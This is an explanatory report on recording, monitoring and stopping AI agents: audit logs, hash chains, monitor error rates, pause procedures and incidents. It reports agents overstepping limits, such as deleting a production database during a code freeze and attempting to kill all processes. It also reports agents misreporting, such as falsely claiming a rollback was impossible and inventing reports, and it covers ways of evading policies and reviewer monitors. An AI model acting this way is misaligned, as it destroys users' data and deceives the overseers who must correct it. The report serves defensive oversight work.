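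The ledger also helped detect deliberate changes. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each of 66 records. Comparing the records with the ledger revealed 64 of these changes and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In all 16 agent frameworks they audited, only the agent's software wrote the record, so an organisation has to add the second record itself.

A missing log entry proves that an event didn't happen only if the log is complete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the approval server's complete log contains no matching approval, so this email disproves the claim. For another, the server had lost its log for that hour, and Zhao calls the result undecidable because an approval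 may have existed.

The shop should treat its own records the same way. If the approval records are complete, one deletion without an approval disproves the claim that Huber approves every deletion. Confirming the claim is harder, because the investigator would need evidence that the database log contains every deletion in the period and would have to match each one to an approval.

### A minimal event record

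Structured events are only as useful as their fields. For agent sessions, a minimal event could look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T02:14:09Z",
  "task": "disk-1112-41c9",
  "person": "jhuber",
  "agent": "disk_agent_7f3a",
  "model_version": "(exact version from the provider)",
  "instruction_source": {
    "started_by": "disk-alert-8841",
    "read_before_call": ["table_sizes:91c2", "orders.log:a41f"]
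  },
  "tool": "delete_archive_rows",
  "arguments": {"older_than": "2019-11-12", "max_rows": 50000},
  "policy_decision": {
    "verdict": "allow", "policy": "db-ops-12", "approval": "ap-2212"
  },
  "result": {"status": "ok", "rows": 50000}
}
```

The model version matters because a provider can update a model without changing its public name. The broker can't observe the version directly, so it has to rely on the agent's software or the provider to report it. The provider's records can serve as a check. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every model call matched their ledger exactly.

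The instruction source is the hardest field to fill in. The broker can record which alert started the task, but nobody can observe which passage in the model's input led to a particular call. The example therefore lists what the agent had read before the call, with a short hash of each item. An investigator can then find the log that contained the delivery note, although the log's presence on the list doesn't prove that the note caused the deletion.

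Attackers can also fake a source. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a rule that flags payments to accounts missing from earlier account data. When they planted one line that made the attacker's account look familiar, 94 percent of the 403 flagged banking runs passed the rule. When they accepted an account only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had made, none of these attacks succeeded, and the rule caught as many other attacks as before.

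The record of policy decisions should include refusals. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. A log that contains only the sent email would hide a possible attempt to get around the policy. The paper also distinguishes actions that appear in the log from actions that an investigator can reconstruct. If the log entry for a database query omits the query's arguments, it shows that the agent ran a query but not what the query was.

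Adding a field to a record doesn't ensure that there will be data to fill it. Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of agent runs used in security research. They found explicit approvals in 0 of 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in STAC and 2 of 571 in R-Judge. None of the runs had timestamps. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, whose rules require the agent to ask before making changes, the user gave permission before a change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs.

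Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields, including the state of the object before and after the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues also record hashes of the agent's program and tools, and the parent event when one agent delegates to another. The shop should record the object's state before any action it may need to reverse, such as enlarging the disk. It should add the parent event as soon as its agents use sub-agents.

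### Replaying a recording and re-running the agent

Replaying a recording means going through the stored events without repeating the actions. An investigator can watch a terminal session, or a program can check the events against rules. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing checking program, using rules such as one requiring approval before any destructive action. No model ran during these tests, and the same recording and rules always give the same result.

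Their results also show that missing fields make recordings harder to check. Five general rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the checker could detect a risky type of action but couldn't distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one.

Re-running the agent starts a new session, which may go differently. Models often choose at random among likely continuations, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the version used that night. The systems have also changed. The old archive rows are gone, so a second run would find a smaller table and might enlarge the disk instead. On the live database, a second run could also delete more data.

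A re-run is still useful for testing an explanation. The shop could restore an isolated copy of the database, give the agent the same instructions and run it twenty times with the delivery note and twenty times without it. If the agent tried to drop the archive table only in the runs with the note, the note would be a likely cause. The runs would show how the agent tends to behave under those conditions, but the original recording would still be the evidence of what it did on 12 November. Replay can't show what the agent would have tried next if the broker had blocked a call.

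### Stated reasoning and observed actions

Agents often write explanations as they work. Before deleting database rows, an agent might write, "I have confirmed that nobody needs these rows." This proves only that the model produced the sentence. If the agent did ask somebody, the records should contain a message and a reply. Records of an action from both the broker and the database are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model's description of what it did.

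An agent's own report of a session is a poor substitute for an action log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared the two in 5,115 sessions. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions. Much of this gap is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More importantly for an investigator, 32 percent of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass", which an action log often can't confirm directly.

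Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records because its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. These are good reasons to keep it out of the main event record, but where the contract allows, the shop should store the reasoning separately for a limited time. A sentence such as "the log asks maintenance staff to drop the archive" could lead an investigator to the delivery note in minutes, and she could then check that lead against the log and the tool calls.

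### Hash chains and outside checkpoints

An intruder who gains control of the log store may try to change the evidence. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value, and even a small change to the record produces a different value. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the text of record *i*, ∥ means joining two pieces of data, *H* is the hash function, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SHA-256 for *H* and "GENESIS" for *h*₀. Its verification program recalculates the chain and reports the first record that doesn't match.

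You can work out a toy version by hand. Suppose the disk agent makes three calls that delete 50, 50 and 12 thousand rows, and each record stores the number of thousands. Each hash is the previous hash multiplied by 31, plus the number in the record, with only the last three digits kept. The starting value is 1.

| Record | Thousands of rows | Original hash | Recalculated after changing record 2 to "5" |
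|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 31 × 1 + 50 = 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 50 | 31 × 81 + 50 = 2561, so 561 | 31 × 81 + 5 = 2516, so 516 |
| 3 | 12 | 31 × 561 + 12 = 17403, so 403 | 31 × 516 + 12 = 16008, so 008 |

If an intruder changes only the second record, its stored hash of 561 no longer matches the recalculated 516. A careful intruder would also replace the later hashes, so the altered chain would pass the test. To detect this, the shop copies the latest hash, 403, to a place the intruder can't change. The altered chain ends in 008, so it doesn't match this checkpoint. Removing the third record also fails, because the chain would then end in 561. The toy function gives no real protection because anyone can find another record with the same hash. There is no known practical way to do this with SHA-256.

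The gap between checkpoints determines how much recent history an intruder can rewrite unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk deployments. The disk agent performs few privileged actions, so the shop can also create a checkpoint after each one. *aiAuthZ* proposes keeping the latest hash in cloud storage that blocks later changes, or in a public append-only log.

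Bindschaedler and colleagues put checkpoints on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events with one checkpoint every 100 events. They say write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A blockchain makes sense when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a record keeper they all trust, which isn't the shop's situation.

The chain and the checkpoint cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the disk agent made a fourth deletion and the recorder missed it, the chain would still end in 403 and match the checkpoint. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a real agent, aider. They made its software leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed verification on all 28. The shop therefore has to compare the chained log with the database's own log regularly, not only after an incident.

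### State transfers inside the agent

Even complete records of tool calls can leave out the cause of an error. Suppose Huber tells the disk agent to keep all payment logs. An hour later, the conversation is too long for the model, so the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary that omits her instruction. The agent then deletes the payment logs. The deletion looks ordinary in the record of tool calls because the mistake occurred when the software wrote the summary.

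Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose recording every point at which the agent's software moves information between the model's input, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such state transfers:

| Transfer | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads the orders log | Source, trust level and hash of the text |
| Context assembly | The software adds a repair guide and old notes to the model's input | Hashes of what it added |
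| Compaction | It summarises the older conversation | Which instructions it kept or dropped |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later | Source of the note and who wrote it |
| Consolidation | The software merges several notes | Which notes it merged, and how far each can be trusted |
| Action | The agent deletes rows | Arguments, approval and how often the agent has used that approval |
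| Rollback | The software returns to an earlier point | Which saved states it restored, and effects it can't undo |
| Delegation | The disk agent starts the log sub-agent | Task, permissions and result |

These failures occurred in earlier tests. In one, the software that shortened conversations kept only 17 percent of users' constraints on average. In another, the software removed part of a conversation from the request, but the model server kept calculations based on the removed text. Those calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

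Shah and Kathrotia built recording software for all eight transfers and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. In 120 of the runs, they inserted faults such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| Recording method | Faults detected | False alarms | Exact cause located |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tracing of the agent's steps | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 20 of 120 |
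| State transfers, fixed checks only | 110 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| State transfers, with model-based checks too | 118 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 118 of 120 |

The fixed checks missed constraints that a summary had lost through rewording, and finding most of those required another model call. Apart from such calls, recording took little time and storage, with median times of about 12 to 82 microseconds per transfer and an average record size of 524 bytes.

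These results probably overstate how well the method would work in an operations team. The researchers chose the fault types and designed the fields that reveal them, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live workloads. Their design also assumes that the agent can't change the log store and that an attacker hasn't taken over the agent's software. The provider of a hosted model may hide its stored calculations, in which case the software can record only that it couldn't check them. For the shop, recording compaction is the most useful addition because the broker and the database can't detect it.

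A good record also depends on someone having made a policy decision. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) that covered the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised.

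In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's normal process changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's, because the tool was available and the account number had the right format. A log of that call would contain the tool and its arguments, but the field for an argument-level decision would be empty. The audit covered public code at fixed versions, and developers can add their own checks. A company that uses the defaults should add the missing argument check to its broker, which can then record each decision.

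### Secrets and personal data in recordings

Detailed recordings capture the data that other controls are meant to protect. Ordinary command output can contain secrets, and the recorder then stores another copy of them in the transcript. A recording of a database session may include customers' addresses, and a screen video also captures anything else open on the screen.

Removing a secret before the recorder saves it is safest, because nobody can then steal it from the recording, but a faulty filter may permanently destroy evidence. The shop can therefore remove passwords and keys before storage, and store personal data encrypted so that most reviewers see only a masked version. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing some technical identifiers, such as those of text segments, as keyed hashes, which are calculated with a secret key. The shop could do the same with customer numbers, so that an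 investigator could tell that two entries concern the same customer without learning which one. An ordinary hash would give less protection, since anyone could hash every possible customer number and look for a match.

A hash chain is meant to reveal deletions, so a log that uses one needs a way to delete old data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates its chain from hashes of the content and stores the encrypted content separately. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the hashes and adds an entry about the erasure. Anyone can still verify the chain afterward.

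Long-term memory makes it harder to decide how long to keep session records. Shah and Kathrotia want organizations to keep any conversation that contributed to a stored memory for as long as the memory exists, so that an investigator can trace the memory to its source. If the disk agent keeps a note for three years, the organization would have to keep the conversation behind it for as long. It would be better to give the agent's notes an expiry date than to keep personal data indefinitely to support them.

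Access to recordings should also be limited. The disk agent shouldn't be able to change its recordings, or to read them, since they may contain data it has no other permission to see. The people who run the agents shouldn't be able to delete the recordings. Anyone who views a recording should have to name the incident that requires it, and each viewing should be logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event with its own key, so the shop could let an outside auditor read three events out of 1,000 and keep the other 997 encrypted. This works only if the shop controls which keys it hands over, because a higher-level key decrypts a whole batch of events.

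### Storage

Storage cost depends largely on the recording format. The following illustrative calculation assumes a company whose agents run 100 sessions a day, each lasting 30 minutes with 400 steps, and which keeps every recording for 184 days, about six months. The figure of 512 bytes per event comes from Bindschaedler and colleagues, and the other sizes are assumptions.

| What the company stores | Per session | For 184 days |
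|---|---|---|
| Structured events, 512 bytes each | 0.2 MB | 3.8 GB |
| Transcript, 4 kB of new text per step | 1.6 MB | 29 GB |
| The full model request at every step | 321 MB | 5.9 TB |
| One 500 kB screenshot per step | 200 MB | 3.7 TB |
| Screen video at 1 megabit per second | 225 MB | 4.1 TB |

The third line is so large because the agent sends the growing transcript to the model again at every step. The last request contains 1.6 MB, and all 400 together contain 4 kB × (400 × 401 / 2), or about 321 MB. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash preserves the same information in much less space, provided the record also keeps the order of the pieces.

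The company could log structured events for every session and save images only when an agent uses a graphical interface. It could also keep recordings of deletions and permission changes longer than those of routine measurements.

### The NIST session-audit control and the EU AI Act

NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, covers session recording in control AU-14, Session Audit. Under this control, an organisation must be able to record, view, hear or log the content of user sessions. It chooses which users or roles can do so and in what circumstances, and must consult its lawyers. Optional additions start the audit automatically when the system starts and let authorised staff follow a session live.

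AU-14 isn't part of the catalogue's standard baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organisation has to select it separately. NIST's definition of a user includes a process that acts for a person, so the control can cover an agent. NIST also warns that session audits can intrude on privacy and slow systems down. Recording every session is easier to justify for an agent that changes production data than for an employee, although the agent's sessions may still contain other people's data.

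The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their use and has no separate category for agents. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Zhao notes, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. It sets minimum logging requirements only for remote biometric identification systems.

| Duty | Who has it | Period |
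|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic event logging (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | The system's lifetime |
| Keep the logs under their control (Article 19) | Providers of high-risk systems | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
| Keep the logs under their control (Article 26) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The same |

Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

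An agent that maintains a shop's orders database probably falls outside these duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but lists other rules for agents that write code and run computer systems. The same database agent could be high-risk if a company used it as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Data protection law applies in either case, so the shop still needs a reason for keeping personal data in its recordings and a date for deleting them.

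Technical standards for the logs are unfinished. Zhao reports that in late September 2026, the draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval, and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage.

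## Reviewing recordings and stopping a session

By December, the investigator can work out from the records how the disk agent came to delete the archive rows, but she can't restore them. Records are still very useful after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages to reconstruct what agents did in one incident and why. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

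To prevent damage, a person or program must read the record while the agent is working and be able to stop the agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for this because an agent's actions cause incidents directly. With a model that only writes text, a person usually has time to notice a bad answer before acting on it.

People can't review everything that agents do. If a large company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them all would take about 1,667 hours, which is a day's work for more than 200 people. The company therefore has to choose which sessions a person reviews.

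### What each review method can find

| Method | What it finds best | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common faults, and how often they occur | Misses nearly every rare event |
| Fixed rules | Violations that somebody described in advance | Misses new problems; flags unusual but proper work |
| Comparison with past behaviour | Sudden changes, such as a login from a new address | Flags new but proper repairs; accepts faults that were always there |
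| Review by another model | Departures from the task that only make sense in context | Believes misleading text in the record; may judge the same session differently twice |

If one of 10,000 sessions is harmful, reviewers who pick 100 at random have a 1 percent chance of including it. The same sample is much better at revealing common faults. If 2 percent of sessions have a particular fault, the sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling also doesn't depend on what anyone considers suspicious, so a small sample is a useful check on the other methods, but it is a weak main defence when one session can do serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its model evaluations, after the fact, and describes this as a gap in its monitoring.

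Fixed rules work well for facts that a program can check exactly. The shop could raise an alarm whenever the disk agent deletes rows without an approval or connects to a system outside its usual three. Such a check takes almost no resources to run, but it catches only the problems that the rule's writer anticipated.

Comparing an agent's activity with its past behaviour can reveal that someone else is using its credential, for example when a login comes from a new address. But an agent's legitimate repairs vary from night to night, so an unusual one also sets off an alarm. A model update can change the habits of many agents on the same day and cause many alarms at once. The comparison also misses anything the agent has always done wrong, because that counts as normal. The method works best on behaviour that shouldn't vary with the repair, such as which outside addresses the agent contacts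 and how much data it sends them.

Another model can read the whole record and compare it with the task, so it might notice that the instruction to "free some space" didn't cover this year's payment logs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), discusses tools of this kind, which search agents' test runs for cheating. A reviewing model also doesn't tire. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted.

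A reviewing model still has to be given the organisation's rules and boundaries. According to gu-log (2026), Claude Code's auto mode comes with more than 20 rules covering matters such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. By default it treats only the current code repository as trusted, so the organisation has to add its own domains and cloud storage. If the shop set up a similar reviewer and forgot this step, the reviewer could mistake copying archive rows to the shop's own cheaper storage for data theft.

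### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one of the 10,000 daily sessions is harmful. A monitor detects 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day:

real alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

The monitor raises about 101 alarms a day, and fewer than one in 100 is real. The base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful, is so low that even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alarms than real ones.

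| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 101 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 11 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 2 | 47% |

Reducing false alarms would help the person who reads the alarms far more than perfect detection would. The usual way to do this is to have a slower, more careful check examine whatever the quick one flags. Suppose the slower check forwards 90 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. About six alarms a day would then reach a person, and one in seven would be real. But the two checks together would detect only 81 percent of harmful sessions. Anthropic's two-stage classifier involves the same trade-off.

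A detection rate for the monitor alone can be misleading. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what developers have published about reviewing their own agents after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of artificial attacks that reach a person, the share that the person then escalates, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

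Human reviewers also make errors. A reviewer who has just dismissed 60 false alarms expects the next one to be false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments, and those environments then stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Ranking alarms by consequence

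At ten minutes each, 101 alarms take about 17 hours to read. If reviewers read them in order of arrival, they may not reach the real one until the next day. Suppose instead that the company sorts them by the harm the agent could have caused. Six involve data sent outside the company or permanent changes to production systems, 25 involve reversible production changes, and 70 involve only reading or test systems. One reviewer can read the six in an hour. Sorting doesn't make the detector more accurate, but reviewers see the potentially most harmful mistakes first, and the company can sample the 70 or leave them until the afternoon.

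The severity of an action's consequences is a poor guide to blame on its own, so when Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions, it used one scale for consequences and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 on the consequence scale, which ran from 0 to 10. If the shop ranked sessions by consequences alone, every proper clean-up of the orders archive would go to the top of the review queue. It could avoid this by also checking each deletion against its approval, so that an approved deletion within its limits would rank below a smaller one that nobody had requested.

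The grades also illustrate the base-rate problem. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, only 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model did the grading, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Published error rates

The most detailed figures are for a related task, in which a model reviews an action just before it runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any action it tries to take outside the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way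 to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test of auto mode. The test used 128 constructed scenarios based on four operations tasks. The scenarios varied in how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
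|---|---|---|
| Codex reviewer, artificial overreaching actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Codex reviewer, injected instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% | Same reviewer |
| Codex reviewer, injected instructions including deletion and tampering | 9.8% | Same reviewer |
| Auto mode, artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
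| Auto mode, operations scenarios summarised by BestHub | 81.0% | 19.8% |

For the disk agent, the 9.8 percent is more relevant than the 0.7 percent, because deletion is the main danger in its work. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The 0.9 percent isn't a pure false alarm rate, since users may have approved some harmful requests.

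Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 overreaching actions, or 81.0 percent. The scenarios were built to be difficult, so they don't show how often auto mode fails in daily use, and the test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the gap between 7 and 81 percent is too large for a company to assume that a developer's figure applies to its own work. The shop could test its reviewer on old disk alerts, including some in which the agent went too far.

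These are error rates per action, and a session contains many actions. The Codex reviewer refused 0.07 percent of all actions in the snapshot. If refusals were independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a session of 400 steps would be:

1 − 0.9993⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 24%

Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, so ending a session at every refusal would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Codex ends a run only after repeated refusals, which also limits how many times an agent can try to get around the reviewer.

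A monitor can also stop working without anybody noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it hadn't spotted earlier. Because the queue is empty both when a working monitor has nothing to flag and when the monitor is broken, the shop should plant a harmful test session every week and check that the alarm reaches a person.

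Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and automated attackers have misled their reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent that deliberately hid its purpose could make a request that looked harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Reviewing the whole sequence of actions catches some of these cases.

### OpenAI's monitor for long sessions

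OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company added such a review. Some of its staff had access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model kept trying after earlier models would have given up, and took unwanted actions that the existing tests hadn't covered. Controls that checked one action at a time weren't enough to catch harmful sequences of actions, and OpenAI paused internal access.

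The developer then built new tests from the failures it had observed. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects it and decides whether to continue. The developer also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

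Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat the same attempt. OpenAI gives no detection rate, but says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It deliberately made the first version cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

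One of the misses deserves a higher grade than OpenAI gave it. When its commands hung, the model issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did no harm. An organisation that ranks alarms by consequence should grade an action by what it would have done if it had worked, because the next attempt may succeed.

### How much an agent does before it stops

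The number of actions an agent takes before a stop depends on its speed and on two delays, the time from the first harmful action to the alarm and the time from the alarm to the moment the agent actually stops:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (detection delay + stopping delay)

If an agent takes two actions a second, the monitor takes 60 seconds to raise an alarm, and a person then needs 30 seconds to stop the session, the agent takes 2 × (60 + 30) = 180 actions before the session stops.

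| Arrangement | Detection delay | Stopping delay | Actions at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that blocks the action before it runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live monitor with an automatic pause | 5 s | 1 s | 12 |
| Live monitor with a person watching | 60 s | 30 s | 180 |
| Alert after 30 minutes, pause after 30 more | 1,800 s | 1,800 s | 7,200 |
| Review six hours later | 21,600 s | 30 s | Usually the whole job |

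Sub-agents multiply this number, as they do during a temporary grant. The number also understates the damage from bulk operations. If each deletion call by the disk agent takes three seconds and removes 50,000 rows, the agent can delete 1.5 million rows in 90 seconds unless the broker limits the total.

The two half-hour delays come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes its monitoring of training and testing in August. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity. For the most serious alerts, its staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The hour excludes any time before the classifiers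 detect the activity, so the total may be longer. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The rule about pausing is worth copying, though with shorter times. Requiring proof to let an agent continue, rather than to stop it, means that an uncertain reviewer will stop it. A small company could go further and pause sessions automatically, since it can resume them after a false alarm. In its evaluations, Anthropic removed both delays for attempts to escape a test environment. When its new classifier detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works only for attempts that the classifier recognises at once. Detecting harm that builds up over several steps still requires a monitor that follows the sequence.

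### Ways to stop a running session

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The next step | A command already running; open database transactions and their locks |
| Cut the connection at the broker | New requests on that connection | The statement the database is executing; new connections, if the agent still has access |
| Revoke the agent's access | Later requests that need the permission | Work that target systems have already accepted |
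| Stop the agent's process | The agent's own program | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and commands on other machines |

A pause preserves the most because the agent keeps its context, so Judith Huber can review what it has done and let it continue if the alarm was false. The broker should enforce the pause by holding back further requests, because the agent's own software might ignore it after an attack. A long pause can delay other programs, because an agent stopped in the middle of a transaction may keep database rows locked that they need.

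Cutting the connection releases the locks, but not always immediately. PostgreSQL rolls back an unfinished transaction when it detects that the client has disconnected. By default, it may not detect this while it is running a statement, so a deletion that the agent sent as a single statement can finish and become permanent. The broker should therefore send a cancel request for the statement before closing the connection.

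Stopping the agent's process destroys whatever the agent held only in memory, including any unsaved part of the transcript. It also doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's credential to another machine, so in that case Huber should revoke access first. If the agent has been manipulated, she should pause it at the broker, cancel the running statement, revoke its access, and save the transcript before stopping the process.

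### Half-finished changes

Stopping an agent can cause an outage of its own. Suppose the disk agent decides to move old archive rows to cheaper storage and shuts down the orders application while it works. The result of a stop depends on how far it has got:

| Last completed step | State after a stop |
|---|---|
| Shut down the orders application | Data intact, but the shop can't take orders |
| Copied half of the old rows | The same, with an incomplete copy in the cheaper storage |
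| Checked the full copy and deleted half of the originals | Nothing lost, but a search of either place alone may miss rows |
| Deleted the remaining originals | Disk space free, but the shop still can't take orders |

If a false alarm halts the agent at any of these points and nobody restarts the application, the shop loses the morning orders the agent was trying to protect. With 100 false alarms a day across a large company, some will halt an agent at such a point.

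The broker can let the running call finish and refuse the next one, unless the alarm concerns the running call itself. For the disk agent's deletion call, this adds about three seconds to the stopping delay. The broker also needs a time limit, or a call that hangs would keep the session open indefinitely. It helps to design tools so that each call takes effect fully or not at all. For example, a deletion tool that works in one transaction deletes either all of its target rows or none of them, whatever happens to the agent.

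A separate program should restart the orders application. Before the disk agent shuts the application down, the agent's tool could register a restart with a small recovery service that has its own account. If the session ended early, the service would check that no copy or deletion was still running and then start the application again. Huber shouldn't ask the stopped agent to do this, because until she has read its records, she can't rule out that its context still contains somebody else's instructions.

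## Incidents in which agents misused or exceeded their access

Two coding agents have deleted live databases, and a research agent has entered the non-public part of a government statistics service. Nobody has reported an outside attacker in any of these cases. Each agent was working on an ordinary task for an authorized user and went beyond what that user wanted.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a browser-based service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. By 18 July, he had ordered a code freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*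 (2025). The agent deleted his production database despite these instructions.

The agent apparently deleted the data using the database access that came with the project, although reports don't identify the account. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said this should never be possible. So an agent whose job was development had permission to delete live data. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and no system enforced it.

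Lemkin recovered his data with a rollback, although the agent had told him that was impossible, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit's documentation had already listed database changes among those a rollback reverses, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. A rollback also discards everything else that has changed since the checkpoint, so a business can lose its most recent records. The documentation describes the feature as restoring the "entire development environment". If that brought back live data, development and production probably shared one database, which would also explain how the agent could delete production data.

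The main public record is the chat log, which Lemkin posted online. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent wrote in the chat that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the agent had been wrong about the rollback and, by Lemkin's account, had invented reports and user data. The database log could show which commands ran and when, but without it the exact times of the deletion and the recovery remain unclear.

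### PocketOS, April 2026

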